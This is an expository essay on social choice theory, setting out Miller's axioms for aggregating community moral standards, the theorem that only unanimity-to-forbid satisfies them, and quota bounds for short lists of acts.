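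A higher quota only partly helps the minority. If forbidding an act takes 901 people, the minority's shops can open on Sunday, but the minority still can't forbid shops from opening on Saturday. Local standards help a minority whose members live close together, since they may be a majority in their own district, but don't help one whose members are scattered across the country.

Another remedy is to give members of small groups extra votes. In the case of the shops, two votes each would change nothing, because the minority would have 200 votes against 900. Extra votes can change the result when the majority is divided. Suppose the town is judging whether mocking the minority's religious dress is acceptable. All 100 members of the minority condemn it, as do 380 of the other residents, while 520 permit it. The community permits the mockery by 520 to 480 if everyone has one vote, but forbids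 it by 580 to 520 if each member of the minority has two.

The argument for the extra votes is that members of the minority are the targets of the mockery and know best what it is like. But a group's small size is not in itself a reason to give it a larger say. The same two votes would help a small sect that wanted to forbid dancing. Most people also belong to several groups, so someone has to decide which memberships earn extra votes. Unequal votes can also favour the powerful. Miller's second exception to anonymity covers parties with unequal rights or bargaining power, such as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, each of which has a veto.

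It seems more reasonable to give a group a larger say only over acts that particularly affect its members, much as consent rules do for individuals. The law can also refer to a narrower group for certain kinds of conduct. Shoenfelt (2002), in *Reasonable Person versus Reasonable Woman*, asks whether it matters which of the two a legal standard names. But a rule that gives each member of the minority two votes on religious dress and one on gambling treats those acts differently before anyone has judged them, so it breaks neutrality between acts as well as anonymity.

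## Neutrality: treating every act alike before the votes are in

Neutrality is the condition on acts that corresponds to anonymity, which concerns the people in a profile. Theorists use the name "neutrality" for at least three different conditions. Unanimity-to-forbid satisfies the one Miller uses as an axiom but fails at least one of the others.

Miller's condition is about labels. Let φ be a permutation of W, which makes the acts trade names, and let φS be the profile after everyone's standard has changed accordingly. A rule is neutral between acts if

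f(φS) = φ(f(S)) for every profile S and every permutation φ of W.

Under a neutral rule, renaming the acts before applying the rule gives the same result as renaming them afterwards. Suppose pornography and spanking trade names in the original example. The profile ({a, g, p}, {a, p}, {a, s}) becomes ({a, g, s}, {a, s}, {a, p}). The majority's standard changes from {a, p} to {a, s}, as neutrality requires, and unanimity-to-forbid returns {a} both times. A rule that needs only one objection to forbid pornography but three to forbid anything else is not neutral, because it returns {a, p} from both profiles.

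A neutral rule cannot favour an act in advance, but it can distinguish between acts by how people judged them, even when the acts have the same number of objectors. Suppose each person divides one point equally among the acts they forbid, and the community forbids everything except the act or acts with the fewest points. This rule is neutral because it never refers to an act by name. Gambling gets ⅓ of a point from Ann, who forbids three acts, and spanking gets ½ from Cara, who forbids two. The community therefore forbids spanking and permits gambling, although each has one objector.

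### Permit and forbid

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, used "neutrality" in a different sense, to mean that if every voter's preference between two alternatives reverses, the result must reverse too. Hansen (2009), in a presentation with the same title, gives a two-thirds requirement as an example of a rule that breaks only this condition of May's. Under that rule, a change fails if 60 of 100 voters want it, and still fails if everyone switches sides and only 40 want it.

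For conduct, the two alternatives are "permit" and "forbid". Neutrality between them requires that if the people who forbid an act in one profile are exactly those who permit it in another, the community forbids it in one profile and permits it in the other. Dietrich and List (2007) call this condition acceptance/rejection neutrality in *Judgment aggregation with consistency alone*. In the original example, only Ann forbids gambling. If all three people changed their minds, only Ann would permit it. Unanimity-to-forbid violates the condition because its default is permission, so it permits gambling in both cases.

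*Judgment Aggregation in Non-Classical Logics* (Porello, 2017) uses a version of neutrality that compares two propositions within one profile. In the original example, Ann and Ben forbid pornography and permit spanking, while Cara does the reverse, so this version requires the community to forbid exactly one of the two acts. Majority rule forbids only pornography, but a rule that requires unanimity to forbid an act permits both.

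A rule can satisfy neutrality between acts, neutrality between verdicts, both or neither:

| Procedure | Neutral between acts | Neutral between verdicts (Dietrich and List's version) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | yes | yes |
| Unanimity-to-forbid | yes | no |
| Majority for affairs, Ann decides the rest | no | yes |
| Majority for affairs, unanimity-to-forbid for the rest | no | no |

Majority voting can forbid everything, as an earlier profile showed, and so can the procedure that lets Ann decide the rest. This is no coincidence. For Ann, Ben and Cara, no anonymous rule can be neutral between verdicts and always leave something permitted:

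1. If the same people forbid an act in two profiles, both profiles are the reverse of some third profile on that act. The community's verdict must therefore be the same in both, so it depends only on who forbids the act. Under anonymity, it depends only on how many people do.
2. Reversing a profile in which one person forbids the act gives one in which two people do. The community must forbid the act in exactly one of these cases.
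3. So for each of the four acts, either one objection or two objections lead to a ban. In both cases at least one person still permits the act. We can therefore give every act the number of objections that bans it, and spread the permissions so that each person permits something. The community then forbids everything.

Dropping anonymity does not help much. Dietrich and List prove that when the propositions have certain mild logical connections, only a dictatorship is both consistent and neutral between acceptance and rejection.

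Anyone who accepts Miller's model therefore has to treat permission and prohibition differently. The model already does so, because it lets a community permit everything but not forbid everything. A ban also restricts people who see nothing wrong with the act, which is a practical reason to make permission the default, but not to let one person keep an act permitted.

### The same supporters, the same verdict

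In judgement aggregation, neutrality usually means that if exactly the same people accept two propositions, the community must accept both or neither, which is how Endriss and colleagues define it. Two acts with the same objectors must therefore get the same verdict.

Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Neutrality and relative acceptability in judgment aggregation*, prove that neutrality under relabelling implies this condition. If everyone who forbids x also forbids y, and vice versa, swapping the two names leaves each person's standard unchanged. The community's standard must also stay the same, so it contains both acts or neither. The converse is false. Suppose the community adopts Ann's standard if she forbids affairs and Ben's otherwise. This rule gives acts with the same objectors the same verdict, but it is not neutral under relabelling because it gives affairs a special role.

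The usual definition covers every proposition about an act, including both "pornography is acceptable" and "pornography is unacceptable". Cara is the only person who accepts "pornography is acceptable", and the only one who accepts "spanking is unacceptable". The community must therefore accept both propositions or neither, which is Porello's condition again. Unanimity-to-forbid breaks the definition here because it accepts the first and rejects the second. It satisfies the definition when the only propositions are that acts are unacceptable.

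Adding independence to neutrality gives a stronger condition, systematicity, under which propositions supported by the same people get the same verdict, even in different profiles. Suppose the people who forbid x in profile S are the same people who forbid y in profile T. We can construct a profile R in which those people forbid only x and y, and everyone else forbids nothing.

1. By independence, x gets the same verdict in S and R.
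2. In R, x and y have the same objectors, so they get the same verdict.
3. By independence, y gets the same verdict in R and T.

So x gets the same verdict in S as y gets in T. If the rule is also anonymous, and extra support for a proposition never leads the community to reject it, Endriss and colleagues note that the rule must be a quota rule with the same quota for every proposition. Neutrality has a similar effect when a group sorts objects into categories. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) considers a family of rules that could use a different method for each object, and shows that neutrality between objects forces them to use the same method for all.

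Miller does not include independence among the four axioms, and considers it undesirable in law because beliefs about one work may be relevant to another. Since the axioms do not require independence, the rule with divided points could treat gambling and spanking differently.

### Why not favour some acts in advance?

Miller defends neutrality between acts by arguing that standards are subjective and that no court or commentator has found a plausible, objective way to compare works. In *Roth*, the Supreme Court ruled out one natural method, which is to compare works by their parts, for instance by counting explicit scenes. Without an objective method, an official who sets a lower bar for banning films than for banning novels has put a personal opinion into the rule before anyone votes.

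This argument is convincing for obscenity. An official could not set a separate threshold for each possible work and would need a general measure, which is missing. But the argument depends on a premise that is less plausible for conduct in general.

Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 adults condemn torturing prisoners, and the same 600 condemn being rude to waiters. Since the two acts have the same objectors, a neutral rule must forbid both or neither. Most people would want the town to forbid torture, and many of them would leave rudeness alone. A neutral rule cannot take into account that torture causes far more suffering, or that its injuries may be permanent. Nor can it require a larger majority to ban criticism of the government than to ban other acts, on the ground that people have a right to criticise it.

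High stakes can also raise the number of votes required. In an example from Terzopoulou and Endriss, six of a governor's ten advisers support both a border wall and higher college fees. The governor requires a simple majority for the fees but two thirds for the wall, because its consequences are more serious, and so raises the fees but does not build the wall. Here high stakes make a proposal harder to approve, whereas in the case of torture they make a ban easier to impose. The threshold should depend on which mistake would be worse, but a neutral rule can take that into account only as far as it can be inferred from the votes.

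A neutral rule also cannot use known similarities between acts. Miller's example is *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* and *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. The rule may use the fact that people tend to judge the two books alike, but not the fact that Mark Twain wrote both. Suppose a film exists in two almost identical versions. Everyone condemns the first, and everyone except one inattentive resident condemns the second. Unanimity-to-forbid bans the first version and permits the second, though an official who knew how similar they were would suspect a mistake.

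### Severity as something people judge

A defender of neutrality can reply that people judge severity too. If one person thinks eating meat is a grave wrong and her neighbour thinks it is harmless, an official who lists it as a minor matter has sided with the neighbour before counting anyone's opinion. Using the same threshold for every act can still produce different results. In the Pew survey, a narrow majority condemned viewing pornography and hardly anyone condemned eating meat, so a majority rule would separate the two without any scale of severity. Neutrality would require the same verdict on torture and rudeness if exactly the same people condemned both, but that would be unusual.

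This reply works when more people condemn the worse act. It fails when equal numbers condemn both acts, because people in Miller's model can only say "forbid" or "permit". Suppose six of ten residents condemn both cruelty to animals and jumping a queue. On a scale from 0 to 10, those six would rate cruelty 10 and queue-jumping 1, and the other four would rate both 0. The profile shows the same six objectors for each act, but not that they consider cruelty far worse.

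Collecting the ratings would solve this problem without giving up neutrality. The average rating is 6 for cruelty and 0.6 for queue-jumping, so a rule that forbids acts with an average above 3 would forbid only cruelty. The rule is still neutral, because if the acts swapped names, their ratings would move with them. So when a rule ignores how serious people think an act is, the cause is the yes-or-no judgements, not neutrality. However, one person's 10 may be another person's 5, and people can exaggerate their ratings to get their way.

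Ratings do not help if people underestimate how bad an act is. If a town rates torturing prisoners at 1, a neutral rule has to treat it like any other act with that rating. Someone who believes that torture violates a right, whatever the town thinks, has to build this into the rule, which is then no longer neutral. Giving up neutrality is hard to justify if the official's task is to report the town's opinion, but much easier if it is to decide what the town may do to its prisoners.

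### Partial neutrality

Rejecting full neutrality does not require an official to rank every act. If everyone accepts some comparison between acts, Miller's argument fails for that comparison but still holds for the rest. Partial neutrality keeps only the relabellings that preserve the structure everyone accepts. If G is the set of those permutations, the condition becomes

f(φS) = φ(f(S)) for every profile S and every φ in G.

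Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara agree that affairs and spanking usually hurt someone who did not consent, and that gambling and pornography usually do not. Four acts have 24 permutations, but only four keep every act in its own group. A rule may now forbid an act in the first group if two people condemn it, and an act in the second group only if all three do. This rule still forbids only affairs in the original profile. But if Ben came to condemn spanking as well, two people would condemn spanking and two would condemn pornography, and the community would forbid spanking but not pornography.

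The rule breaks full neutrality but satisfies Miller's other three axioms. It also never forbids everything, because it would forbid all four acts only if the three people gave at most two permissions in total, and each of them permits at least one act. Accepting the grouping therefore lets the community forbid some acts that not everyone condemns.

The alternatives may also be ordered. In *The Limits of Tolerance*, Miller places them on a line, as with political opinions from left to right. Strong neutrality applies to every relabelling that preserves which points lie between which others, including those that reverse the line. Weak neutrality applies only to those that also preserve the line's direction, which suits driving speeds because "high" and "low" are not interchangeable.

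Even weak neutrality prevents a rule from using numerical distances. Suppose the highest speeds that three people consider reasonable are 60, 70 and 110 km/h. Their average is 80. But if we convert the speeds to kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of speed, then average them and convert back, we get about 83 km/h. The middle limit is 70 on either scale. Miller thinks a court may reasonably ignore the distances between speeds, since nobody has an objective formula for converting speed into reasonableness. For truly quantitative standards, such as a range of temperatures, the numbers carry information and these axioms are less suitable.

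Partial neutrality requires less when people accept more structure. If everyone ranked the four acts from worst to least bad, without ties, the only permutation that preserved the ranking would be the one that changes nothing, so the condition would require nothing. Miller's version avoids this because a line has infinitely many points and can be stretched or compressed in many ways without changing their order.

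Terzopoulou and Endriss propose a one-way condition that still constrains verdicts when the list of acts is short. Suppose everyone accepts that torture is worse than rudeness. If the same people condemn both and the community forbids rudeness, it must also forbid torture, but it may forbid torture alone. The condition does not require a complete ranking. If people disagree about whether affairs are worse than spanking, the official can apply the condition in both directions, so that the two acts get the same verdict whenever the same people condemn them.

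## Responsiveness: no one condemned because others grew more tolerant

Unanimity, anonymity and neutrality between acts do not settle how the community's standard should change when people change their minds. Responsiveness does, provided that all the changes go in the same direction. Take two profiles, S and S*, and suppose that each person forbids nothing in S that they permit in S*. The community must then forbid nothing in S that it permits in S*:

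if Sᵢ ⊆ S*ᵢ for every person i, then f(S) ⊆ f(S*).

Miller's reason for the axiom comes from criminal law. Suppose a bookseller stocks a novel that the community permits. Some residents then come to accept books they used to condemn, and nobody becomes stricter. If the community's standard now forbade the novel, a court could convict the bookseller because residents had become more tolerant, a result Miller calls perverse.

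The condition also works in reverse, because it does not matter which profile came first. If everyone becomes stricter or stays the same, the community cannot start to permit something it used to forbid.

Despite its name, the axiom never requires the community's standard to change, so even the rule that forbids nothing satisfies it. The axiom also does not apply when opinions move in different directions, such as when Ben drops his objection to pornography but starts to condemn gambling. Ann, Ben and Cara have about 5.7 million pairs of different profiles, but only 271,250 of these pairs, just under 5%, have one profile in which everyone is at least as permissive as in the other. In a large town, some people will nearly always become stricter while others relax, so a real defendant could seldom show that a court had broken the axiom. It mainly tests whether a rule's results for different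 profiles are consistent with each other.

Many familiar rules satisfy responsiveness. Under a fixed quota, an act can become forbidden only if it gains objectors, which cannot happen when people only withdraw objections. Dictatorship satisfies the axiom because the community's standard changes exactly as the dictator's does.

### How tolerance can lead to a ban

Three people judge the acts a, b and c, and a rule forbids whichever act the most people condemn. At first they all condemn a, and person 1 also condemns b. Then all three drop their objections to a.

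| | Person 1 forbids | Person 2 forbids | Person 3 forbids | Objections to a, b and c | Community forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | {a, b} | {a} | {a} | 3, 1, 0 | {a} |
| After | {b} | nothing | nothing | 0, 1, 0 | {b} |

Nobody became stricter, and b has one objector both times. The community now forbids b only because a no longer has more objectors.

The rule needs a patch before it counts as an aggregation rule in Miller's model. If all the acts have the same number of objectors, they all have the most, and the rule would forbid everything. This happens when nobody condemns anything, and also when the three standards are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. So let the rule forbid nothing whenever all the acts tie. The patched rule satisfies the other three axioms:

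- Unanimity: if everyone holds the same standard and it forbids something, the acts in it have three objectors each and the others have none, so the community adopts that standard. If everyone forbids nothing, all the acts tie and the community forbids nothing.
- Anonymity: the rule uses only the number of objectors, not their identities.
- Neutrality between acts: if two acts trade names, their numbers of objectors move with them.

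The patched rule even forbids every act that everyone condemns, since no act can have more objectors. Its only fault is how its answers change between profiles.

The patch adds more failures of the same kind. When the standards are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, each act has two objectors and the community forbids nothing. If the third person stops condemning c, a and b have the most objectors, and the community forbids both.

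In *The Problem of Obscenity*, Miller finds the same fault in an attempt to fix majority voting. The "semi-majority rule" follows the majority unless that would forbid everything, in which case it forbids only what everyone condemns. In the profile ({a, g, p}, {a, p, s}, {a, g, s}), a majority of Ann, Ben and Cara condemns each of the four acts, so the rule forbids only affairs, which all three condemn. If Ann then decides that gambling is acceptable, gambling no longer has a majority against it, so the rule follows the majority and forbids pornography and spanking as well as affairs.

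Under both rules, the verdict on one act depends on how many people object to the others. That makes sense in an election, where someone has to win. If the leading candidate's supporters desert her, the runner-up should take her place, even without gaining any votes. But a community does not have to forbid anything, so when people come to accept one act, there is no reason to forbid another in its place.

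### Similar conditions in voting theory

May's theorem uses a stronger condition, called positive responsiveness. When people choose between two alternatives and x is winning or tied, x must win outright if one person changes their mind in its favour. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, extend the condition to more than two alternatives. If x and y tie, and one person who ranked y above x reverses that ranking, then x must remain chosen, y must drop out, and no new alternative may join x. Miller's axiom does not ensure that every individual's preferences matter, but they explain that this condition does.

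An example in Hansen's presentation of May shows the difference. A group adopts an alternative only if everyone prefers it, and otherwise declares a tie. If 100 voters split 50 to 50, the result is a tie, and it remains a tie after one voter changes sides. The rule therefore violates positive responsiveness, although extra support for an alternative never harms that alternative.

In Miller's model an act is either permitted or forbidden, so there are no ties to break. If the rule judges each act separately, May's condition then requires only that the winning verdict still win when it gains a supporter. Unanimity-to-forbid meets that requirement. This is consistent with May's theorem, which singles out majority rule, because unanimity-to-forbid is not neutral between verdicts.

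A third condition, which Dietrich and List call reinforcement monotonicity, requires that the group's judgement not change when someone adopts it as their own. Averaging fails this test. Suppose five people in a group of ten estimate a quantity at 10 and the other five at 20, so that the average is 15. If one person then moves from 10 to 15, the average rises to 15.5, away from the view that person has just accepted. Yet averaging passes the numerical equivalent of Miller's test, because the average never falls unless someone's estimate falls.

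A rule can also satisfy reinforcement monotonicity and fail responsiveness. One such rule adopts the complete standard that the most people hold. Suppose two of five people condemn only affairs. The third condemns only pornography, the fourth pornography and gambling, and the fifth pornography and spanking. The community condemns only affairs, because no other standard has two holders. If the fourth person then accepts gambling and the fifth accepts spanking, three people condemn only pornography, so the community starts to condemn it. Three of the five condemned pornography all along, so one could argue that the first verdict was the mistaken one. Responsiveness implies only that a fair rule cannot give both verdicts.

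Dietrich and List consider reinforcement monotonicity open to dispute, since averaging seems a plausible method. They require it mainly because a rule without it sometimes rewards people for misreporting their judgements.

### Responsiveness without independence

Independence lets only judgements about an act affect the verdict on that act. Combining it with responsiveness gives monotone independence, under which the community must not start to forbid an act that gains no new objectors, even if opinions about other acts change. Unlike responsiveness, this condition applies when Ben stops condemning pornography and starts condemning gambling. If the community permitted pornography before, it must still permit it. The verdicts on affairs and spanking must stay the same, because the same people still object to them.

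Responsiveness alone does not imply independence. Miller gives the example of a rule with two cases. If each person permits exactly one act, the community permits only the act or acts that the most people permit. Otherwise, it forbids only what everyone condemns. Suppose the possible acts are spanking, pornography, gambling and affairs. Ann and Ben permit only spanking, and Cara permits only pornography, so the community permits only spanking. If Ann comes to permit gambling as well, the second case applies, and the community forbids only affairs. Pornography has become acceptable although nobody's view of it has changed, so the rule violates independence.

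The rule is nevertheless responsive. Suppose each person permits only one act. If someone becomes more tolerant, that person then permits at least two, and the rule switches to unanimity-to-forbid. This switch cannot add a ban, because the first case already forbade everything that everyone condemned. Further tolerance never returns the rule to the first case.

Miller wants responsiveness in law but not independence. Independence would require an official deciding about *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* to disregard everything residents think about *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Miller accepts that independence might be preferable to responsiveness in other settings, and shows that replacing responsiveness with independence barely changes what the axioms together imply.

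The two positions are compatible, but responsiveness limits how opinions about one work may affect the judgement of another. Objections to *Huckleberry Finn* may count against *Tom Sawyer* but never in its favour, so a responsive rule cannot judge a work by how it compares with others. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 adults condemn a certain film. An official who judged films by comparison would permit it if 90 of the adults condemned every other film, but forbid it if only 10 condemned any of the others. The official would do this even if the only difference between the two cases was that people had become more tolerant of the other films.

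Each resident has already made any comparisons they think relevant before reaching a verdict on the film. This answers the defence that the official should compare films because words such as "offensive" are comparative and 60 objections mean more in a town that rarely objects. If the official compares the films again, the result is a ban that the residents' change of mind gives them no reason to want.

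### When judgements carry information

In *The Limits of Tolerance*, Miller applies responsiveness to ranges, such as the range of driving speeds that a person considers reasonable. If each person's new range contains their old one, the community's new range must contain its old one. A driver who accepts a wider range of speeds has become more tolerant. The case for the axiom is weaker when judgements are evidence about a fact, because an expert who gives a wider range of estimates may simply know less.

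Suppose three engineers estimate how high a river could rise in a severe flood. Their ranges are 4 to 6 metres, 5 to 7 metres and 6 to 8 metres, and the panel averages the lower and upper ends to get 5 to 7 metres. The third engineer then changes her range to 0 to 20 metres. There are at least two ways to treat her answer:

| | Panel's range | Contains the old range of 5 to 7 metres? |
|---|---|---|
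| Keep her in the average | 3 to 11 metres | yes |
| Ignore her answer as useless | 4.5 to 6.5 metres | no |

Ignoring her violates responsiveness, because the panel's range used to include a level of 6.8 metres and now excludes it, although no engineer has ruled out anything they previously thought possible.

Miller sees a case for either treatment. A very wide range may be useless, but it may also be a valuable sign that nobody knows much, which a responsive rule would take into account. Which treatment is better depends on why she changed her answer. If she realised she had never studied this kind of river, the panel can reasonably rely on the other two. If she discovered the gauge all three had used was broken, the others should be less confident too, and the wider range is the better answer. Her range is 0 to 20 metres in both cases, so a rule that uses only the ranges must treat them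 the same way.

Yes-or-no judgements can raise the same problem. Suppose 10 of a city's 100 restaurant kitchens are dirty, and an inspector fails 90 kitchens, including all the dirty ones, so a failed kitchen has a one in nine chance of being dirty. The next year she is more lenient and fails only 12 of the same 90, again including all 10 dirty ones, so the chance rises to five in six. A city that closes kitchens only when they are probably dirty would close none in the first year and 12 in the second, because she became more lenient. This breaks responsiveness, but it is a sensible use of her reports. Similar reasoning could justify ignoring anyone who condemns nearly everything, until they become more selective.

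A community standard of obscenity is different because residents' judgements are part of what the court is trying to find out, not evidence of some further fact about the book. If Ann used to condemn nearly every novel and now condemns only one, her objection to that novel may be better considered than before, but it is still one person's objection. Miller also assumes that standards are informed and reflective, which leaves less to infer from how strict people are.

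That assumption often fails, and the model has no way to record "I don't know". A resident who drops an objection because she is no longer sure counts as permitting the act, just like one who has decided it is harmless. This does little damage in a criminal trial, where there are good reasons to give the defendant the benefit of the doubt. It is more worrying when the act is a factory's handling of a dangerous chemical. If residents withdraw their objections because they no longer understand the process, a responsive rule can only keep the community's standard as it is or relax it, although their confusion may be a reason for more caution.

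## What the four axioms imply together

Many rules satisfy any given three of the four axioms, but very few satisfy all four. The reason is easiest to see in the earlier profile that caused trouble for majority voting, where Ann permits only spanking, Ben only gambling and Cara only pornography.

| | Affair (a) | Gambling (g) | Pornography (p) | Spanking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | forbids | forbids | forbids | permits |
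| Ben | forbids | permits | forbids | forbids |
| Cara | forbids | forbids | permits | forbids |
| Number who forbid | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

1. All three people forbid affairs, so the community forbids affairs.
2. Suppose gambling and spanking trade names. Ann then permits only gambling and Ben only spanking, which is the same as if the two had exchanged standards. By neutrality, the community's verdicts on gambling and spanking must change places. By anonymity, its standard must stay the same. Both can happen only if the two acts have the same verdict. The same argument applies to pornography and spanking.
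3. The community therefore forbids gambling, pornography and spanking, or permits all three. If it forbade them, it would forbid everything, which the model does not allow. So it permits all three, although two of the three people condemn each one.

Responsiveness extends this result to more tolerant communities. The original example, with standards {a, g, p}, {a, p} and {a, s}, differs from this profile only in that Ben also permits spanking and Cara also permits gambling. Since nobody is stricter, the community cannot be stricter either, so it must still permit gambling, pornography and spanking. Every rule that satisfies the four axioms therefore returns {a} for the original example, as unanimity-to-forbid does.

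### Miller's theorem

Miller proved the general result in *Community Standards*. Suppose each of the n people permits at least n acts. A rule that satisfies the four axioms then forbids exactly the acts that everyone forbids:

if |W \ Sᵢ| ≥ n for every person i, then f(S) = S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ.

Here W \ Sᵢ is the set of acts that person i permits, and |W \ Sᵢ| is the number of acts in it. The proof has three steps.

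1. In every profile, the community forbids whatever everyone forbids. This follows from the unanimity axiom and responsiveness, by the earlier argument about the intersection of the standards.
2. Take a profile T in which each person permits exactly one act and no two people permit the same one. Let wᵢ be the act that person i permits. If w₁ and wᵢ trade names, persons 1 and i have in effect exchanged standards, so by neutrality and anonymity the two acts have the same verdict. If the community forbade one of the acts w₁, …, wₙ, it would forbid them all. By step 1 it also forbids every other act, because everyone does. It would then forbid everything, so it must permit w₁, …, wₙ.
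3. Now take any profile S in which each person permits at least n acts, and any act x that at least one person permits. Let that person become so strict that they permit only x. Then go through the other people in turn, and let each keep permitting only one act, different from those already taken. This is always possible, because each person has at least n acts to choose from and the others have taken at most n − 1. The result is a profile like T, so the community permits x. Everyone is at least as permissive in S, so by responsiveness the community permits x in S too.

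By step 3 the community forbids nothing that anyone permits, and by step 1 it forbids everything else.

Suppose 999 of a town's 1,000 adults condemn a film, and each adult permits at least 1,000 works. Now suppose the remaining adult comes to condemn everything except the film, and each of the others comes to condemn everything except one book, a different book for each. By step 2, the community must permit the film and the 999 books. Since everyone has become stricter, the community must also have permitted the film at the start, when only one adult did.

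In *The Problem of Obscenity*, Miller points out that a weaker version of the unanimity axiom is enough for the theorem: if all members of a community hold the same standard, the community must forbid at least everything that standard forbids. The other axioms then imply that the community permits whatever everyone permits.

The theorem needs all four axioms. Miller (2009), in *Essays on Law and Economics*, proves this by giving, for each axiom, a rule that breaks only that one. The rule that breaks neutrality forbids whatever everyone forbids, and also forbids one named work if anyone objects to it. It can never forbid everything, because everyone would have to condemn all the other works and at least one person would have to condemn the named work too, which means that person would condemn everything.

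When people judge several issues at once, the theorem requires each person to permit, on each issue, at least n times as many acts as there are issues. The proof needs this many because it gives every person a different act for each issue.

### When people permit very few acts

In the original example, Ann permits only one act, so Miller's condition does not hold, yet the four axioms still determine the result. The proof needs only a way to match each person with a different act that they permit, which is a weaker requirement than n permitted acts per person. If someone also permits an act x that is not in the matching, we can match that person with x instead, and everyone still has a different act. Every act that anyone permits therefore belongs to some matching, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

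For three people and four acts, only 125 of the 3,375 profiles satisfy Miller's condition, because each person may then forbid at most one act, while a matching exists in 3,125 profiles.

In the other 250 profiles, some group of people together permit fewer acts than the group has members. For instance, Ann and Ben may both permit only spanking. The unanimity axiom settles the ten of these profiles in which all three people hold the same standard. A rule that satisfies all four axioms could therefore differ from unanimity-to-forbid in at most the other 240.

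Miller's example of such a rule is the one that satisfied responsiveness but not independence. It differs from unanimity-to-forbid only when each person permits exactly one act. For Ann, Ben and Cara, the two rules differ in 36 profiles, those in which two people permit one act and the third permits another. Miller's rule then forbids the third person's act, which unanimity-to-forbid would permit. By step 1, any other exceptional rule must also be stricter than unanimity-to-forbid where the two differ.

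These exceptions matter little when there are many acts. With every possible work in W, Miller expects each person to permit far more works than the community has members. The thesis makes W infinite and requires each person to permit more than a zero share of it. Even one per cent of an infinite set like Miller's contains infinitely many works, which is more than enough for any number of people. In this version the exceptions disappear, and unanimity-to-forbid is the only rule that satisfies the four axioms.

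### The ban on forbidding everything

None of the four axioms favours permission over prohibition. The theorem's tolerant conclusion comes from the restriction that the community may not forbid everything, which the proof uses at the end of step 2. Without that restriction, majority rule and every other quota rule satisfy all four axioms.

How convincing the theorem is therefore depends on the restriction. In *The Problem of Obscenity*, Miller defends it by saying that a standard forbidding every possible form of expression makes little sense in a society committed to free speech. Miller also considers the objection that the restriction may seem unnecessary, because the rest of the legal test already protects works with serious value and works that do not depict sexual conduct. Many books and films would therefore stay legal even if the community condemned every work.

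Miller replies first that a community's standard covers all works, including those the law protects anyway, and that these protections exist to check that courts apply the standard properly. The second reply is that "obscene" means much worse than average, and not everything can be worse than average. This is hard to reconcile with responsiveness, under which an official may not judge works by comparing them with one another. Miller could answer that a standard has to make sense as a whole, however the official arrives at it.

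The restriction against forbidding every work in W is most plausible when the profiles that make it matter are least likely. It would be absurd for a community to forbid everything if W contains every possible work, even cookery books and railway timetables, but no real community would come close to a majority against every one of them. If W contains only explicit works without serious value, a majority might well condemn them all, but forbidding them all would then be much less absurd.

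Suppose each person must permit at least half of all acts, instead of at least one, while the community still need only permit at least one. Majority rule can then never forbid everything. If it did, fewer than half of the people would permit each act, so the average person would permit fewer than half of the acts. Majority rule would therefore satisfy all four axioms and always return an admissible standard. Miller's proof would fail because step 2 relies on people who permit only one act each.

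A defender of Miller's model could object that this requirement excludes people for being too strict, and that nobody has a good way to count possible acts. But we can also treat it as a prediction about what people think, and it seems a safe prediction for standards that cover all conduct or all books. The theorem shows that only unanimity-to-forbid, or something very close to it, meets the four axioms in every conceivable community, but majority rule could still meet all four in a community like those that exist.

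A defender could reply that a rule should cover every case in advance. A court that adopts majority rule would then need a provision for profiles in which the majority condemns everything, and that provision would break one of the axioms. Miller's example is the "Bible-majority rule", under which a work is permissible if a majority permits it or if it is the Bible. This rule always leaves something permitted but breaks neutrality by giving one book special treatment. The semi-majority rule, which forbids a work only if everyone condemns it when the majority condemns everything, breaks responsiveness. These are faults in a rule, but they affect people only if the community could become strict enough to need the provision.

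### Short lists

The next two results follow from Miller's model but are not Miller's theorems. The first concerns lists with fewer acts than people. The theorem does not apply to such lists because nobody can permit n acts.

Suppose 1,000 residents of a town judge four routes that lorries could take through it. Lorries have to get through, so neither a resident nor the town may forbid all four. If the town forbids a route only when at least 751 residents forbid it, the town can never forbid all four. Each resident permits at least one route, so the residents give at least 1,000 permissions. If the town forbade all four, each route would have at most 249 permissions, making at most 996 altogether, which is fewer than 1,000.

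The same argument works for k acts and a quota of q people. If the community forbids everything, at most n − q people permit each act, so there are at most k(n − q) permissions. There must be at least n, because each person permits something. The community can therefore never forbid everything if k(n − q) < n, or equivalently if

q > n(1 − 1/k).

This bound is exact. If q is lower, n permissions can be spread over the k acts so that no act receives more than n − q, and the community then forbids everything. Every quota rule satisfies the four axioms, and one above the bound also returns an admissible standard from every profile.

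| Number of acts | The quota must be above | Lowest safe quota for 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 501 |
| 3 | 66.7% | 667 |
| 4 | 75% | 751 |
| 10 | 90% | 901 |
| 100 | 99% | 991 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1,000 |

With two acts, a simple majority is enough. With a hundred acts, a town can forbid one only if more than 99% of its residents object. Once there are as many acts as people, the only safe quota rule is to require unanimity to forbid an act.

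Short lists raise the quota less because one act is a larger share of a short list. More generally, if each person must permit at least a share r of the acts, any quota above 1 − r is safe. Requiring each person to permit one act out of four gives a quota above 75%, and the earlier requirement to permit half of all acts gives a simple majority.

Similar bounds apply to many other group decisions. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation By Quota Rules*, work out which thresholds guarantee various kinds of rational group judgement when the propositions are logically connected. Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice*, study voting rules that give people no reason to misstate their preferences, and express the limits on quotas as a system of linear inequalities. In one of their examples, three people choose among three options and each prefers a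 different one. If they vote separately on whether to reject each option, a majority rejects each one, much as a majority of Ann, Ben and Cara condemned each act.

The restriction does not make sense for every list. A town needs at least one lorry route, but if it asks its residents about four kinds of cruelty to animals, it has no reason to permit at least one of them. Without the restriction, the town can use a simple majority, whatever the length of the list.

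Even where the restriction makes sense, the quota depends on how finely the list divides the acts. Miller remarks in the thesis that someone could add a small spot of blue paint to a picture without changing anyone's judgement of it. This suggests a further axiom, replication invariance. If we add a copy of every act to the list, and everyone judges each copy like the original, the community must also judge each copy like the original and keep its verdicts on the originals unchanged.

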